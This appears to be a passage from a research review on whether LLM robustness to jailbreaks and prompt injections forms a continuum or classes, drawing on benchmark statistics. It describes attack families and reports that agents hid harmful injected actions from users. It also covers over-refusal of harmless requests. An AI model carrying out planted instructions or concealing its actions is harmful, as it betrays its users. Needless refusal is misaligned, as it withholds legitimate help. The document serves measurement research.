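The union is less sensitive to useless settings, but it combines the effect of changing settings with the effect of repeated attempts. Each setting produced one answer per request, so testing 36 settings also meant making 36 attempts at each request. If every attempt against Llama-3.1-8B had succeeded independently at the mean rate of 2.7%, the formula for the attempt budget would give a union of about 62%, more than the 43% observed. The gap between the best setting and the union could therefore come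 partly from repetition. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the best setting 36 times as well. The study also covers only two attacks and a few small open-weight models, but its practical point that a score from one setting can't represent a whole attack seems sound.

### Which scale suits a test for classes

The crowding of percentages at 0% and 100% can also distort MAXCOV results. A small change in log-odds changes a success rate p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. The covariance of two success rates includes this factor once for each rate, so the same variation in robustness produces a covariance about 28 times as large at 50% as at 5%. A pure continuum can therefore produce a curve with a central peak, as a class would. Comparing the curve with simulated data offers some protection, as it does with skewed indicators.

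Log-odds remove this distortion, but they are undefined at 0% and 100%. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) deals with this by moving such scores inwards by half a trial. With 50 trials, a score of 0% becomes 1%, or log-odds of −4.6. With 1,000 trials it becomes 0.05%, or −7.6. All the models that never failed get the same value, set by the number of trials, so they can form a false class at the end of the scale. Log-odds also can't recover differences between models that disappear when the attacker gets many attempts. They work best with the success rate on a single attempt, estimated from many repetitions.

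Another option is to count the attempts before the first harmful response, which can separate models that all score close to 100%. ReNeLLM needed an average of between 2.5 and 7.1 calls on the five models that He and colleagues tested, although its success rates on them differed by only 2.5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues use a related measure, the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. The attack that randomly alters letters needed 484 attempts per request to reach 95% against Llama-3.1-8B, and their method predicted 466 from the first 200. If each attempt has the same small probability p of succeeding on every request, the average wait is 1/p attempts, so its logarithm spaces robust models almost as log-odds do.

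Requests that never succeed are difficult to score, and He and colleagues count them as having used the whole budget. With a budget of 100 calls, a model that fails on the first call for half the requests and never fails on the rest averages 50.5 calls, about the same as a model that fails on every request after about 50. It would be better to record a request that never succeeds as "more than 100", as medical researchers do with patients still alive when a trial ends.

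The full curve of success against budget keeps the most information, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting it. It distinguishes the two invented models that both score 10% on one attempt, and it shows the budgets at which a score stays at 0% or 100%. However, taxometric procedures need one number per indicator, so researchers have to choose what to take from the curve. They should avoid budgets at which most models have the same score. In *Pothead or pot smoker?*, a taxometric study of cannabis dependence, one set of curves was only slightly closer to a continuum than to a class, perhaps because the indicators were yes-or-no answers, which can vary little.

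The most suitable indicator is probably the log-odds of success on one attempt, measured separately for each family of attacks, with the full curve as a check. Researchers could then repeat the analysis with a larger budget and a second judge. If the division between classes appears only in percentages, or only at 100 attempts, it probably comes from the measure. The full curve matters most where two models' curves cross, as they do for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, because which model is more robust then depends on the number of attempts. Resistance to a single attempt and resistance to a thousand may therefore have to count as separate indicators.

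## Whether robustness is one trait or several

"Robust" and "brittle" can name two groups of models only if models that resist one kind of attack also tend to resist others. If a model's resistance to role-play attacks didn't help predict its resistance to encoded requests, there would be no single scale on which to look for two groups, and calling a model robust would mean little without naming the kind of attack.

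Suppose models fall into two classes on each of two unrelated traits. Role-play attacks succeed against a given model either 10% or 70% of the time, and so do encoding attacks, so there are four kinds of model. A benchmark that averages the two success rates would give scores of 10%, 40% and 70%. Models that are weak only against role-play and models that are weak only against encoding would both score 40%, and both would pass if the benchmark required a score below 50%.

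Traits can also be separate and still closely related, so the strength of their correlations matters at least as much as their number. If resistance to role-play and resistance to encoding correlated at 0.9 across models, a buyer would lose little by treating them as one trait. If the correlation were 0.2, the buyer could infer much less about either from a good average.

### How researchers count traits

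Researchers usually start with the correlations among many scores and ask how few factors can reproduce them. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the scores that factor accounts for. In parallel analysis, the researcher generates random data with the same number of models and scores, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one usually found in the random data. Fit indices measure how well the correlations that the factors imply match the observed ones.

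Researchers can also fit statistical models with one, two or more traits and test how well each one predicts responses left out of the fitting. Traits that only describe noise don't improve these predictions.

### Harm, truthfulness and over-refusal

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, most of which consist of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model does well by answering them. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on these eight estimates for the 134 models with complete scores.

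A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance but fitted the data poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of error, was 0.32, and researchers usually want a value below 0.06. Two factors accounted for 69% of the variance and three for 77%. With three factors, another common index of fit passed its conventional minimum, but the RMSEA was still too high.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first factor refusal strictness. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A high score on this factor may therefore reflect little more than a readiness to refuse, which is a poor measure of adversarial robustness because models are also meant to answer harmless questions.

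The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The third, contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness and grouped AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions. This pairing is odd because AdvBench is a list of plain harmful requests, so one would expect it to be grouped with HarmBench. The reason may be that AdvBench and Health-ORSC were the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by checking responses for set phrases. Models that refuse in words this method misses would do badly on both, whatever the requests were about.

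The researchers are most confident that there are at least two traits. When they fitted item response models directly to 5,055 prompts, adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for language models left out of the fitting. A third trait helped about half as much, and a fourth helped very little. The two-trait model had the best BIC.

### Harmful requests alone

Truthfulness is, unsurprisingly, a separate trait from refusal, and few people would count it as part of robustness. A fairer test of the one-trait view would use only harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using the published results of HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard.

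Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed between 92% and 94% of prompts on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the pass rate was 67% across 81 models and 398 prompts. Two language models had rated every response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave the top mark.

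They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models to the rest, and repeated this five times with different responses hidden. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the statistical model gave to the result that occurred. A lower log-loss is better. The last column of the table converts each log-loss into a typical value of q.

| Prompts | Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
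|---|---|---|---|
| All 398 | Best single scale | 0.322 | 72% |
| All 398 | Three scales | 0.258 | 77% |
| Without copyright | Single scale | 0.293 | 75% |
| Without copyright | Two scales | 0.278 | 76% |

The three scales follow HarmBench's division into 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They predicted better than the best single scale all five times. Seven scales, one for each topic, did slightly better than three, with a log-loss of 0.255. When the software chose the scales, any number from two to ten gave a log-loss of about 0.28, so these data don't show how many traits there are.

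The copyright prompts are the most likely to measure a separate trait. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training. Declining to reproduce one is also a different behaviour from declining a dangerous request. The copyright scale correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two scales, which correlated with each other at 0.79.

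Without the copyright prompts, two scales still predicted better than one all five times, but the improvement was about a quarter as large. Even that may be an overestimate. On the full set of prompts, the type of single-scale model used in this second comparison had a log-loss of 0.470, far worse than the 0.330 of a simpler version that it contains as a special case. This suggests that the software did not estimate so many parameters well from only 81 language models. Direct and contextual requests probably measure slightly different things, but one could treat them as a single trait for many purposes.

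Combining the scales still hides differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matched on overall score, and found 13 prompts that one developer's models passed significantly more often than the other's. When they matched the models on separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such prompt remained. They caution that these scores could have absorbed real differences between the developers because they come from the same prompts.

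### One dominant dimension

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that safety could be treated as one dimension. They tested 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 prompts in ten languages. They collected ten responses to each prompt in each language from every configuration, 1.9 million in all. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required. Models that refused one category of harm generally refused the others.

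They repeated the analysis on a second dataset, XSafety, with 53 configurations. The ratio fell to 3.31, which they call borderline.

The 61 configurations came from only 16 language models, most of them run at four randomness settings. Two settings of the same model differed in estimated ability by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar success rates. The data therefore contained closer to 16 independent cases than 61. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same ranking when they refitted their item response model with one configuration per language model, but the item response model assumes a single ability from the start.

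Eight configurations of xAI's Grok may also have contributed to the large first eigenvalue. These versions answer without reasoning first, and they gave harmful answers to 35% of the English prompts. No configuration from another company exceeded 12% across the ten languages. If a few models fail far more often than the rest on every topic, failure rates on different topics will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated among the other models.

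A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 models are each tested on 100 prompts about fraud and 100 about weapons. On each topic, 90 models pass 99% of prompts on average, the other ten pass 50%, and all other differences are due to chance. The two scores correlate at about 0.98 across all 100 models, but at zero among the 90 safer ones. A factor analysis would find one dominant dimension, but that dimension would only separate the ten weak models from the rest.

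### No common factor

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a recorded series of actions was unsafe, InjecAgent whether it follows instructions planted in a tool's output, and AgentHarm whether it carries out harmful tasks. Eighteen models had scores on all three.

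The benchmarks ranked these models very differently, with a median correlation between benchmarks of 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm and one of the worst on InjecAgent, where GPT-4.1-nano came first. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model like Llama-3.1-8B may have scored well partly because it couldn't complete the tasks.

Wang and colleagues' parallel analysis of the three safety scores and two tests of general knowledge retained no factor. This is only limited evidence against a common trait, because the result was close. With 18 models and five scores, the threshold they report for retaining a factor works out at about 44% of the variance. The first component accounted for 41% when they used the models' ranks and 49% when they used the scores themselves. They draw no conclusion about latent factors.

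Their early results show that correlations from small panels of models are unreliable. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which would suggest that models better at recognising danger are worse at refusing to cause it. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

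### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which tests the researchers included. A suite with harmful requests, harmless requests and factual questions will yield more factors than one with only harmful requests. The single dimension that Zhang and colleagues found may be much the same as refusal strictness, one of the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. The agent benchmarks are even more varied because they require models to judge as well as to act.

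Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same prompts if they set out to answer different questions. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a single scale to each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. On every benchmark, the estimated abilities and the raw scores ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. A model that passes more prompts nearly always gets a higher estimate, so most tests would produce this result whether they measured one trait or several. Stewart and colleagues compared a single scale with several and found the single scale inadequate. Spagliardi and colleagues don't claim that the benchmarks share a trait, and they cite the variety of harms as a reason not to expect the benchmarks to agree.

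Saturation can raise or lower the number of factors an analysis finds. If almost every model passes almost every prompt, the few failures are partly accidental, so correlations between prompts are weak. But if the failures are concentrated in a few weak models, the correlations are strong and one dimension dominates, as in the fraud and weapons example.

Noise in single responses also weakens correlations. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with one known trait, and the first component recovered 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per prompt, but each of their scores combined at least 200 prompts, which averages out most of this noise.

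Differences between judges can add dimensions that don't come from the models. Each of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used had its own judge. When they questioned the same models again, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of prompts for TruthfulQA, whose judge measures how similar an answer is to reference answers, and on 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer, a collection of harmful requests scored by a classifier. Zhang and colleagues used one judge throughout, which removes differences between judges, but any consistent error it makes about a model's style of answering would affect every topic and look like a common trait.

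The samples of models are also small and far from random. Developers release families of similar models, so the 81 models in the HELM study, for example, are not 81 independent cases. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a new training method could strengthen or eliminate a correlation that holds among them.

### Plain requests and real attacks

A more serious limitation is that most prompts in these studies are plain harmful requests. They test whether a model refuses direct requests, so the results are only partial evidence about adversarial robustness.

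Even MultiJail, the dataset behind the multilingual study, consists mostly of plain harmful questions. A language model rated 45 of its 315 English prompts harmless or nearly so. Translation into a less common language can serve as an attack, but for 22 of the 61 configurations the most harmful answers came in English, so for those models translation worked more like a defence.

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark is a partial exception. It tests whether models stay safe when the style of a harmful request changes, and in the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues it belonged to the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Resistance to this mild disguise therefore seems to go along with ordinary refusal, though resistance to stronger attacks may not.

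Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, compared four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. With no attack, and with each model always choosing its most likely next token, none gave a harmful answer, so a test of plain refusal would have given all four a perfect score. They then placed each request in 18 jailbreak templates, and three of the four models gave at least one harmful answer to every request.

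The jump from 0% to 100% exaggerates the effect of the templates. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 responses for each template, so a request had up to 1,800 chances to succeed. One mistaken verdict from the judge was enough to count a request as a success.

Their other measure adds up the probabilities of a model's likely continuations that a judge considered harmful, so it doesn't depend on a lucky sample. For plain requests, the total was 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Under the most effective template for each request, it was about 0.91 for the Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral looked much less safe than the Qwen models before the attack but somewhat safer during it. In this comparison, the safety of a model's plain answers didn't predict its resistance to attack, though three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

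The agent study gives some evidence in the other direction. Wang and colleagues also measured how safely models responded to 50 harmful requests in three jailbreak templates. After they adjusted for general knowledge, this measure correlated at 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) with safety on AgentHarm across 19 models, but at only 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) with resistance to planted instructions on InjecAgent. The difference fits the distinction between jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, though the intervals are too wide to be sure of it.

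### Attacks that suit particular models

Even among jailbreaks, success depends on the combination of attack and model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares four families of attack on three of Anthropic's models. An automated search that adapts to the model's replies succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts against each model. A single persuasive message succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5. Success rates therefore varied between models by a factor of less than two for the search and by a factor of 18 for persuasion. But the four families ranked in the same order of success against all three models, so some attacks may be stronger than others whatever the target.

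*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compared 30 attacks on ten models and also found that success varied widely across attacks, even against newer models. But some models were weak against almost all the attacks, with average success rates of 78.8% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% against GPT-4o and 71.4% against Qwen3-14B. This is roughly what one would expect if models differed in general resistance and also had weaknesses to particular attacks.

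The clearest evidence about particular weaknesses comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small base models, three trained on each of 25 datasets. The three differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values and the order of the data. Each base model then went through the same safety training twice, with different seeds, giving 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

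If resistance to jailbreaks were a single trait, any given prompt would break two equally robust models equally often, and the correlation between their results across prompts would be close to 1 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same first training run. It was 0.811 for models with different first training runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed.

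With correlations near 0.8, prompts that are dangerous for one model tend to be dangerous for another. But the remaining differences survive a second round of safety training, so they are stable properties of a training run. Results on 50 random prompts were enough to pick a model's twin out of all 75 runs 98% of the time. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in safety training, and in 27% of pairs that differed in the first training run.

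Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in how often a model broke overall to the choice of training data, 32% to the first training run and 19% to the seed of the safety training, though the intervals are wide. A developer can apparently influence a model's general resistance through the data, but where its weak spots are depends largely on chance.

These models have about a billion parameters, and the judge recorded whether they refused, not whether their answers were harmful. Larger models with more safety training may have fewer such quirks. If the pattern holds for them too, no small set of traits will fully describe a model's resistance. A general trait would predict a model's average result, but testers would still have to look for each new model's particular weaknesses.

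### Why factors do not rule out classes

All the item response models in these studies assume that traits are continuous. The studies compare one continuous trait with several, but not with a set of classes. Finding three factors is therefore not evidence that models differ only by degree. The equivalence between classes and factors implies that four classes could produce three factors, and that two classes could produce the dominant dimension in the multilingual study. The ten weak models in the fraud and weapons example are such a class.

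The results count against the simplest version of the class hypothesis, in which every model is either robust or brittle and all members of a class have the same chance of passing a given prompt. This version is a special case of a single scale, with ability limited to two values. If the best single scale predicts HarmBench responses less well than three scales do, then two uniform classes will also predict them less well.

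Models could still fall into distinct classes even if robustness varies within each class, and there could be separate classes for separate kinds of attack. For example, models might divide sharply in their resistance to planted instructions but differ only by degree in their resistance to role-play. Averaging the two could hide the division.

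## How models are spread on jailbreak benchmarks

If language models were either robust or not, few should score in the middle of a jailbreak benchmark, and the same models should do well whichever attack the testers used. Supporting the stronger claim that some models are unbreakable would require at least one model that nobody has broken. Most published datasets cover only about a dozen models, which is too few for a formal test, but a wide gap in scores or a reversal in the rankings would still be visible.

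### Small and large models

The most suggestive gap comes from version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, which appeared in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models through a commercial hosting service. They left out closed products, so the results provide little evidence about models behind a developer's own filters.

The researchers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. In an earlier screening of 12 models, at least two had answered each request unsafely but most had handled it safely, so attacks could still make responses less safe. They then gave the eight models each request both unaltered and altered by jailbreaks. The analysis covers 11 attacks, because the judge had a problem with a twelfth.

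Attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues call this increase of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models, which implies a mean of about −0.5 points for the five larger ones if every model counts equally. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

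The 21-point difference between the groups is too large to be random variation in responses, but it doesn't show that the models fall into two classes. With only eight models, a smooth effect of size could look much the same. Size may not be the cause, because Gemma 4 31B is only just over the boundary and still had a negative gap. Two of the three small models, Gemma 3N and Qwen 2.5 7B, also come from older generations, so training methods could explain the difference just as well.

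The choice of attack settings may have widened the gap. Maple and colleagues tried various settings on three models, two of them small, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was later among the eight models tested, and one attack had also used it to write prompts. The researchers acknowledge that its gap may be too large as a result.

They offer three possible explanations for the negative gaps. The model may have failed to decode or follow the altered request, the judge may have failed to understand a disguised answer, or the model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused. The first seems less likely for large models, which should be better at decoding than small ones. The third would be real protection against known attacks, but might not extend to unfamiliar ones. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

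The judge's errors make small gaps especially hard to interpret. On 859 human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged 37.9% of responses even if all of them were safe, and the reported figure was only 18.65%. The labelled responses all came from attacks and were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's many plain refusals. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, and they may differ between small and large models.

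Sampling noise also affects the results. If a model's true rate without an attack is 11%, the rate measured on 264 requests has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Using the same requests in both conditions cancels part of this noise, but a gap of 3.3 points could still easily be smaller or larger in another test.

Finally, a model with a negative gap can still have serious weaknesses. Across the eight models, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text succeeded only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. A hypothetical model that gives unsafe responses to 11% of plain requests, 30% under two of the attacks and 5% under the other nine would average 9.5% under attack. Its gap would be negative even though two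 attacks nearly triple its failure rate.

### Where the averages fall

*Jailbreak Foundry* gives a better view of how models differ across many attacks. It used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from published papers, and the rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. It then tested all 30 on ten models, with GPT-4o judging whether each attack succeeded. Six of the models are closed and can be tested only through an interface that may include filters.

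Some of the average attack success rates suggest that models fall into two groups. Attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B and 29.5% against GPT-5.1, but more than 71% of the time against Qwen3-14B, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. That leaves a gap of about 42 percentage points between the groups.

The other five models probably fill much of it. The study sorts its attacks into four families by how they search for a working prompt, and each family's average success rate across all ten models was between 49.4% and 60.3%. The overall average must lie in the same range. Given the five known averages, the other five models must average between 46% and 68%. Some of these five could be at one end and the rest at the other, but at least one, GPT-4, had intermediate results. One family of attacks succeeded against it 45.0% of the time and another 71.5%.

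The older models' high averages may partly reflect which attacks get published. The researchers tried to reproduce published results for 30 attacks, and 28 of those results were against GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Attacks that failed on these models would have been less likely to be published. Developers of newer models also had more time to train against the older attacks.

A much larger set of models shows little sign of dividing into two classes. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 79 models on 2,622 prompts from a jailbreak collection, including 254 harmless requests as a control. They mapped the models so that those with similar responses were close together. The attack success rate changed fairly smoothly across the map, but this is only a visual impression, since they didn't test whether a smooth pattern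 fit better than one with two classes.

Helm and colleagues looked for clusters in a slightly larger set of 82 models. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0 means that the clusters overlap. The best score was 0.25, for three clusters of 67, 12 and 3 models, and two clusters scored 0.23. They think the three clusters reflect real differences in behaviour, but the separation is weak. The clusters are also based on the content and style of the responses rather than on success rates, although the models in the smallest cluster have unusually low success rates.

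The robust end of the scale has no obvious gap. The five models that the researchers picked as sources of well-written refusals, because of their low jailbreak success rates, had rates of 2.6%, 3.5%, 9.5%, 9.6% and 12.5%. The average across all the models was 51% when responses were judged with a list of refusal phrases and 23% when they were judged by a language model. The two methods ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so switching methods would move many models across a fixed cut-off without changing their order much.

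A single model's success rate can also vary widely with its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, whose success rate was close to the median, with 100 different system prompts, and its success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. The weights were the same throughout, so classifying a model as robust or brittle would require specifying the system prompt too.

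Models also differ by degree in how well they resist indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models worked as agents, and participants planted instructions in emails, code files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and didn't reveal this to the user in its final reply. The organisers asked for vendors' filters to be switched off, so the results are for the models alone.

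Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. Part of this difference arises because an attack counted as a success only if the model also hid the harmful action. The table shows how often four models hid the harmful actions they carried out. Dividing a model's success rate by this share gives a rough estimate of how often it carried out the action, hidden or not.

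| Model | Success rate | Share of harmful actions hidden | Estimated rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

The difference between Opus and Gemini shrinks to about eightfold when attacks count as successful even if the action isn't hidden. Part of the difference comes from tasks in which the model operates a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in these tasks and 8.9% of the time when it used other tools.

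After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, 30% against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% against Nova 1 Premier and 53% against Qwen3 VL. These figures look more like points along a range than two clusters. The exact gaps between them mean little, because most of the attacks had originally succeeded against the most vulnerable models.

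### Whether models keep their places

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the most and least robust models performed fairly consistently across attacks. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Against GPT-OSS-120B, half of the 30 attacks never succeeded, and only five succeeded at least 20% of the time. However, an attack that obscures the request succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, and one that sets the request in a report succeeded 51% of the time. These two attacks account for almost half of the model's average attack success rate.

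GPT-5.1 is harder to place. Six attacks never succeeded against it, but another succeeded 94% of the time. That attack succeeded 100% of the time against Qwen3-14B and never against GPT-OSS-120B, so a tester who used only that attack would have grouped GPT-5.1 with the brittle models. Attacks that present the request as code, equations or some other formal structure succeeded against GPT-5.1 65.2% of the time, close to their 66.0% average across all ten models. Attacks that obscure the request succeeded against it only 26.0% of the time.

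The robustness ranking of two models can even reverse from one type of attack to another. Attacks that try many random variants succeeded 50.9% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 45.0% against the older GPT-4. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies succeeded 26.8% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 71.5% against GPT-4. The attacks had different attempt budgets, so comparisons between types are somewhat rough, but that doesn't explain the reversal because both models faced the same attacks with the same settings.

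In the prompt injection competition, by contrast, the order of the models stayed largely the same from start to finish. Dziemian and colleagues also found no clear relation between the attack success rate against a model and the number of people who had attacked it, which suggests that the differences came from the models themselves. But participants could choose their own attacks, so each model's rate was an average over many kinds of attack, and the order might be different for a particular kind.

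The type of attack seemed to matter less here than in *Jailbreak Foundry*. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, with success rates from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for inserting fake reasoning, a less than threefold difference, compared with 17-fold between models. The strategies may differ more than this suggests, because a typical attempt combined about four, which brings their average success rates closer together.

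In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time against other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and never against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models at different levels of robustness fail in qualitatively different ways, which would favour treating robustness as a category rather than a continuum.

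A single continuous scale would produce the same pattern. Suppose the log-odds of success equal the strength of the attack minus the resistance of the model. Half of all attacks have a strength of 2 and the rest have a strength of −1, while one model has a resistance of 3 and another a resistance of 0. The chances of success are then as follows:

| Attack | Against the resistant model | Against the vulnerable model |
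|---|---|---|
| Strong | 27% | 88% |
| Weak | 2% | 27% |

An attack that has succeeded against the resistant model is almost certainly strong, so it has an 84% chance of succeeding against the vulnerable model. An attack that has succeeded against the vulnerable model might be strong or weak, and it has only a 21% chance against the resistant one. This asymmetry comes from selecting attacks that have already worked, and it can arise even if the models fail in the same ways. The results suggest that prompt injections differ in general strength, which fits a common scale of robustness better than a separate set of weaknesses for each model.

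Resistance to injection and resistance to jailbreaks may still be different things. In the competition, 4.8% of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded, a much higher rate than for the Claude models, and participants successfully attacked DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where it was tested. Yet later models from the same two developers had negative gaps on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. This is only weak evidence, because the developers may have improved their models in the meantime.

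### Capability and developer

The competition gives little evidence that robustness simply increases with capability. If it did, the smooth growth of capability would be a good reason to expect a continuum. Attack success rates correlated at −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is compatible with a strong link or none.

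Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks on them in the competition succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Within the Claude 4.5 family, though, robustness rose steadily with capability. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe affect its robustness more than its capability does. If so, models may cluster by developer, but they wouldn't necessarily form two groups, since there are many developers.

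The evidence on capability-based scaling described earlier seems to conflict with this result, because attacks there succeeded less often when the target was more capable than the attacker. The two results can be reconciled because the attackers and targets were different. The earlier attackers were language models with a wide range of abilities, and many of the targets were small. In the competition, people, some of them very skilled, attacked models near the top of the capability range, where models differ less and the effect of capability is harder to detect.

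### Is there a model that nobody has broken?

Participants in the competition broke all 13 models. They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose nearly linearly with the number of attempts, at about one per 200 attempts for Opus and one per 12 for Gemini, and there was no sign that any model would stop failing. Participants could reuse a successful attack with small changes, so the linear trend doesn't show that each model has an endless supply of separate weaknesses. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only minor variations.

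One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored zero in the study by Helm and colleagues. It mostly returned brief messages from a content filter, which the researchers counted as refusals. The zero is therefore a result for the model with its filter, tested once on each prompt. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, one attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a different set of requests.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by then, and all were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

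The institute also measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards consistently enough to help a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) distinguishes this from a one-off failure. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a similar change between model generations as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

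A system that resists jailbreaking for 7 hours is very different in practice from one that resists for 10 minutes, but both eventually fail, and there is no obvious reason other systems couldn't fall in between. The time also depends on the kind of harm. Davies reports that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Anyone who calls a system robust would therefore have to specify which harms they mean.

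Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, which could point to two groups. One would expect roughly this if closed systems have filters and other protections outside the model that people running an open-weight model can remove or never had. But a ratio between two averages doesn't show whether the groups overlap.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

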